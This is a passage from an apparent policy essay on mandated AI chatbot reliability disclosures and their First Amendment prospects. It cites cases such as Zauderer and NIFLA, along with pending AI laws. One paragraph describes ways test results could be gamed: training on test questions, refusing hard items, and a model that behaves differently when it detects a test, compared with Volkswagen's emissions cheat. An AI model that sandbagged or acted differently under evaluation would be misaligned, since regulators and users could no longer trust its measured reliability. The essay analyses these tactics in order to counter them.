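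Error rates are the most useful figures for comparing products, and they would be easier to audit than to produce. If a company reported that its chatbot got 95 percent of tax questions right, a regulator could test it on 400 new questions. If the regulator found 91 percent, the margin of error would be about 2.8 percentage points either way. The 4-point gap would be larger than that, so the regulator would have good reason to ask how the company got its figure.

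It is harder to stop companies from gaming the test. A company could train its model on the questions, test only a version reserved for paying customers, or have the model decline anything difficult. A law could counter these tactics by requiring secret questions, a test of each version the company offers, and separate figures for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would be harder to catch. Volkswagen used a similar method in diesel cars, with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

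If confidence ratings worked, they would help the employee most, because they apply to the specific answer on the screen. At present, though, they would be the worst choice for a mandate. Well-calibrated ratings can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, and an inspector cannot tell from a single "80 percent" rating whether the company complied.

A legislature could combine error rates with high-stakes warnings. For example, the product could display a notice under a tax answer saying that it got 88 of 100 test questions about personal taxes right, with a link to the test. This would correct an exaggerated version of claim (b) while the employee was deciding whether to file, but it would not identify which answers were wrong.

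### What the First Amendment allows

American courts often review laws that compel speech as strictly as laws that forbid it. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three standards. Strict scrutiny, the usual standard for laws that dictate the content of speech, requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. *Central Hudson*, an intermediate test for commercial speech, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. *Zauderer* is the most lenient, and most disclosure laws that qualify for it survive.

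In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and many people do not know the difference between fees and costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. It held that a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio did not need a survey to show that the ad could mislead people, because the Court considered that risk self-evident.

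In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court narrowed that rule. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state programs that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services and abortion is a controversial topic. It also rejected a notice for unlicensed centers, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the 29-word notice, in as many as 13 languages, could drown out a center's own message. But the Court did not question the legality of "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products."

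Appeals courts have applied these cases unevenly. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule making shops warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. It later rejected cancer warnings about the food chemical acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more cautious about disclosures that undercut a company's message than about ones that only explain how a product works.

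The Ninth Circuit's most recent indication of which disclosures a state can require came in a climate ruling on 9 November 2026. The court allowed California to make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that duties to report emissions from suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk were probably unconstitutional, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The ruling is encouraging for laws that require a company to measure its own product, but less so for laws that require it to describe wider risks.

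The same court is now considering an AI law. xAI sued to block AB 2013, the law on training data, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it. He thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech because they help people compare models. But he applied *Central Hudson* and not *Zauderer*, which he associated with misleading advertising, and he cautioned that xAI might still win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

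Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* reports that Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed a challenge to the state's algorithmic pricing notice in October 2025, finding that the required sentence was factual. Retailers appealed to the Second Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026) compares the notice to cigarette warnings, while EPIC (2026) defends it as telling shoppers how sellers set prices. The appeal is the closest parallel to a chatbot banner because both involve one fixed sentence about software.

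Two New York rulings from August 2026 reached opposite results. A federal judge upheld the state's law on disclosing content-moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*, although the Ninth Circuit had blocked a similar California law. Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* reports that three weeks earlier, the Second Circuit struck down a New York City law requiring delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' data. The delivery-app ruling is less relevant to chatbots because that law required companies to share personal data with other businesses, not to inform buyers.

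### How each design would fare

A fixed banner on a general-purpose chatbot should survive a First Amendment challenge. CCIA argued that courts allow mandatory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible," but that is hard to reconcile with the phone-radiation ruling. Nobody seriously disputes that chatbot answers may be wrong, and OpenAI voluntarily displays a notice saying so. The New York bill was more vulnerable because of its scope. *NIFLA* requires a mandatory warning to address a real harm, and a warning about inaccuracy addresses none on a tool that generates fantasy art. Limiting the duty to products that answer factual questions from the public would remove most of that problem.

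Warnings on high-stakes answers are better matched to actual harm, but their wording matters. "AI wrote this answer and it may be wrong" is factual, while "Do not rely on this answer" is advice that would make the company argue against its own product. Putting the warning inside the answer is also legally riskier than putting it beneath, because courts apply stricter review when a disclosure cannot be separated from protected expression, and chatbot answers may be protected.

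An error rate is factual if the law specifies the test and the questions have settled answers. Most questions about who can take a tax deduction have settled answers, but far fewer questions about history or the news do, and officials would have to approve the answer key for those. A law that covered those fields would start to resemble the misinformation reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit rejected.

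A law requiring a confidence rating on each answer is the hardest to defend. The company would have to make a new judgment about its own words every time someone asked a question, and nobody can check from one answer whether an estimate like "70 percent" is right. If the law also required the chatbot to express doubt in its wording, the state would be editing the answer itself.

A legislature could make any of these laws easier to defend by showing that it corrects a false impression. Some judges and companies want to limit *Zauderer* to deceptive speech, and Bernal's opinion leans toward that reading. If surveys showed that users greatly overestimate how often a chatbot is right about taxes, an error-rate notice would qualify even under this narrow reading. So whether fluent answers imply claim (b) matters in constitutional challenges to disclosure laws as well as in deception cases. New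 York's bill contained no findings about what users believe.

### Disclosures that critics of the FTC would accept

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF oppose the FTC's proposal partly because it would push companies to admit to ideological aims, but they think some factual disclosures could survive a legal challenge. One is a model card, a short standardized summary of technical facts, similar to a nutrition label. Another is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. The prompt already exists, so publishing it would not force the company to write anything new or take a side. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89 percent of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts.

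Claim (c) is that the product would say if it did not know, and claim (d) is that it aims at the best answer. A system prompt with instructions to sound certain or avoid admitting ignorance would be good evidence about both claims. But a model can also acquire those habits in training, and the prompt would not reveal them.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF are more doubtful about benchmark scores. Reviews of existing benchmarks found that many do not clearly define what they measure, few use statistical tests, and factors unrelated to a model's ability affect the results. The groups conclude that a mandate today would probably raise First Amendment concerns, though they would reconsider once the field has reliable, widely accepted tests. This objection is strong against a compulsory score for something as abstract as "reasoning" but weaker against a test of ordinary tax questions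 marked by accountants, although the questions would still have to represent what people ask.

### A duty to have evidence

Instead of requiring a notice, governments could enforce the existing substantiation rule. Once a survey had shown how reliable users think a product is, based on its design and answers, the company would have to produce evidence for that level of reliability. If the evidence fell short, the company could run a proper test, change the product, or correct the impression in its own words.

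This approach would handle Hochul's objection better than an exemption for art, because a tool that draws dragons makes no implied claim about tax law and so would need no evidence about it. Sayyed supports applying the substantiation doctrine to AI. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, from the free-speech group FIRE, urges lawmakers to enforce existing fraud laws before adding new ones. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF see substantiation as a good use for benchmarks in the meantime, but they mean claims that companies choose to make in advertising. They would probably object if a regulator inferred the claim from the product's answers.

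One drawback is that a regulator would have to prove the implied claim separately for each product, and a new model might replace the one in the survey before the case ended. Another is that the test results would stay in the company's files unless a settlement made them public, so neither the employee nor a reviewer comparing chatbots would see them.

A legislature could reduce both problems by offering companies a choice. The law could presume that a company had not misrepresented its reliability in the fields tested if it published error rates from an approved independent test and displayed them where users ask questions. Other companies would have to defend their evidence if a regulator asked for it. Because publication would be voluntary, the compelled-speech objection would be weaker, though a court might still object if the penalty for staying silent were severe. The presumption should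 expire when the company releases a new model, so that a good score for an old product does not protect a worse new one.
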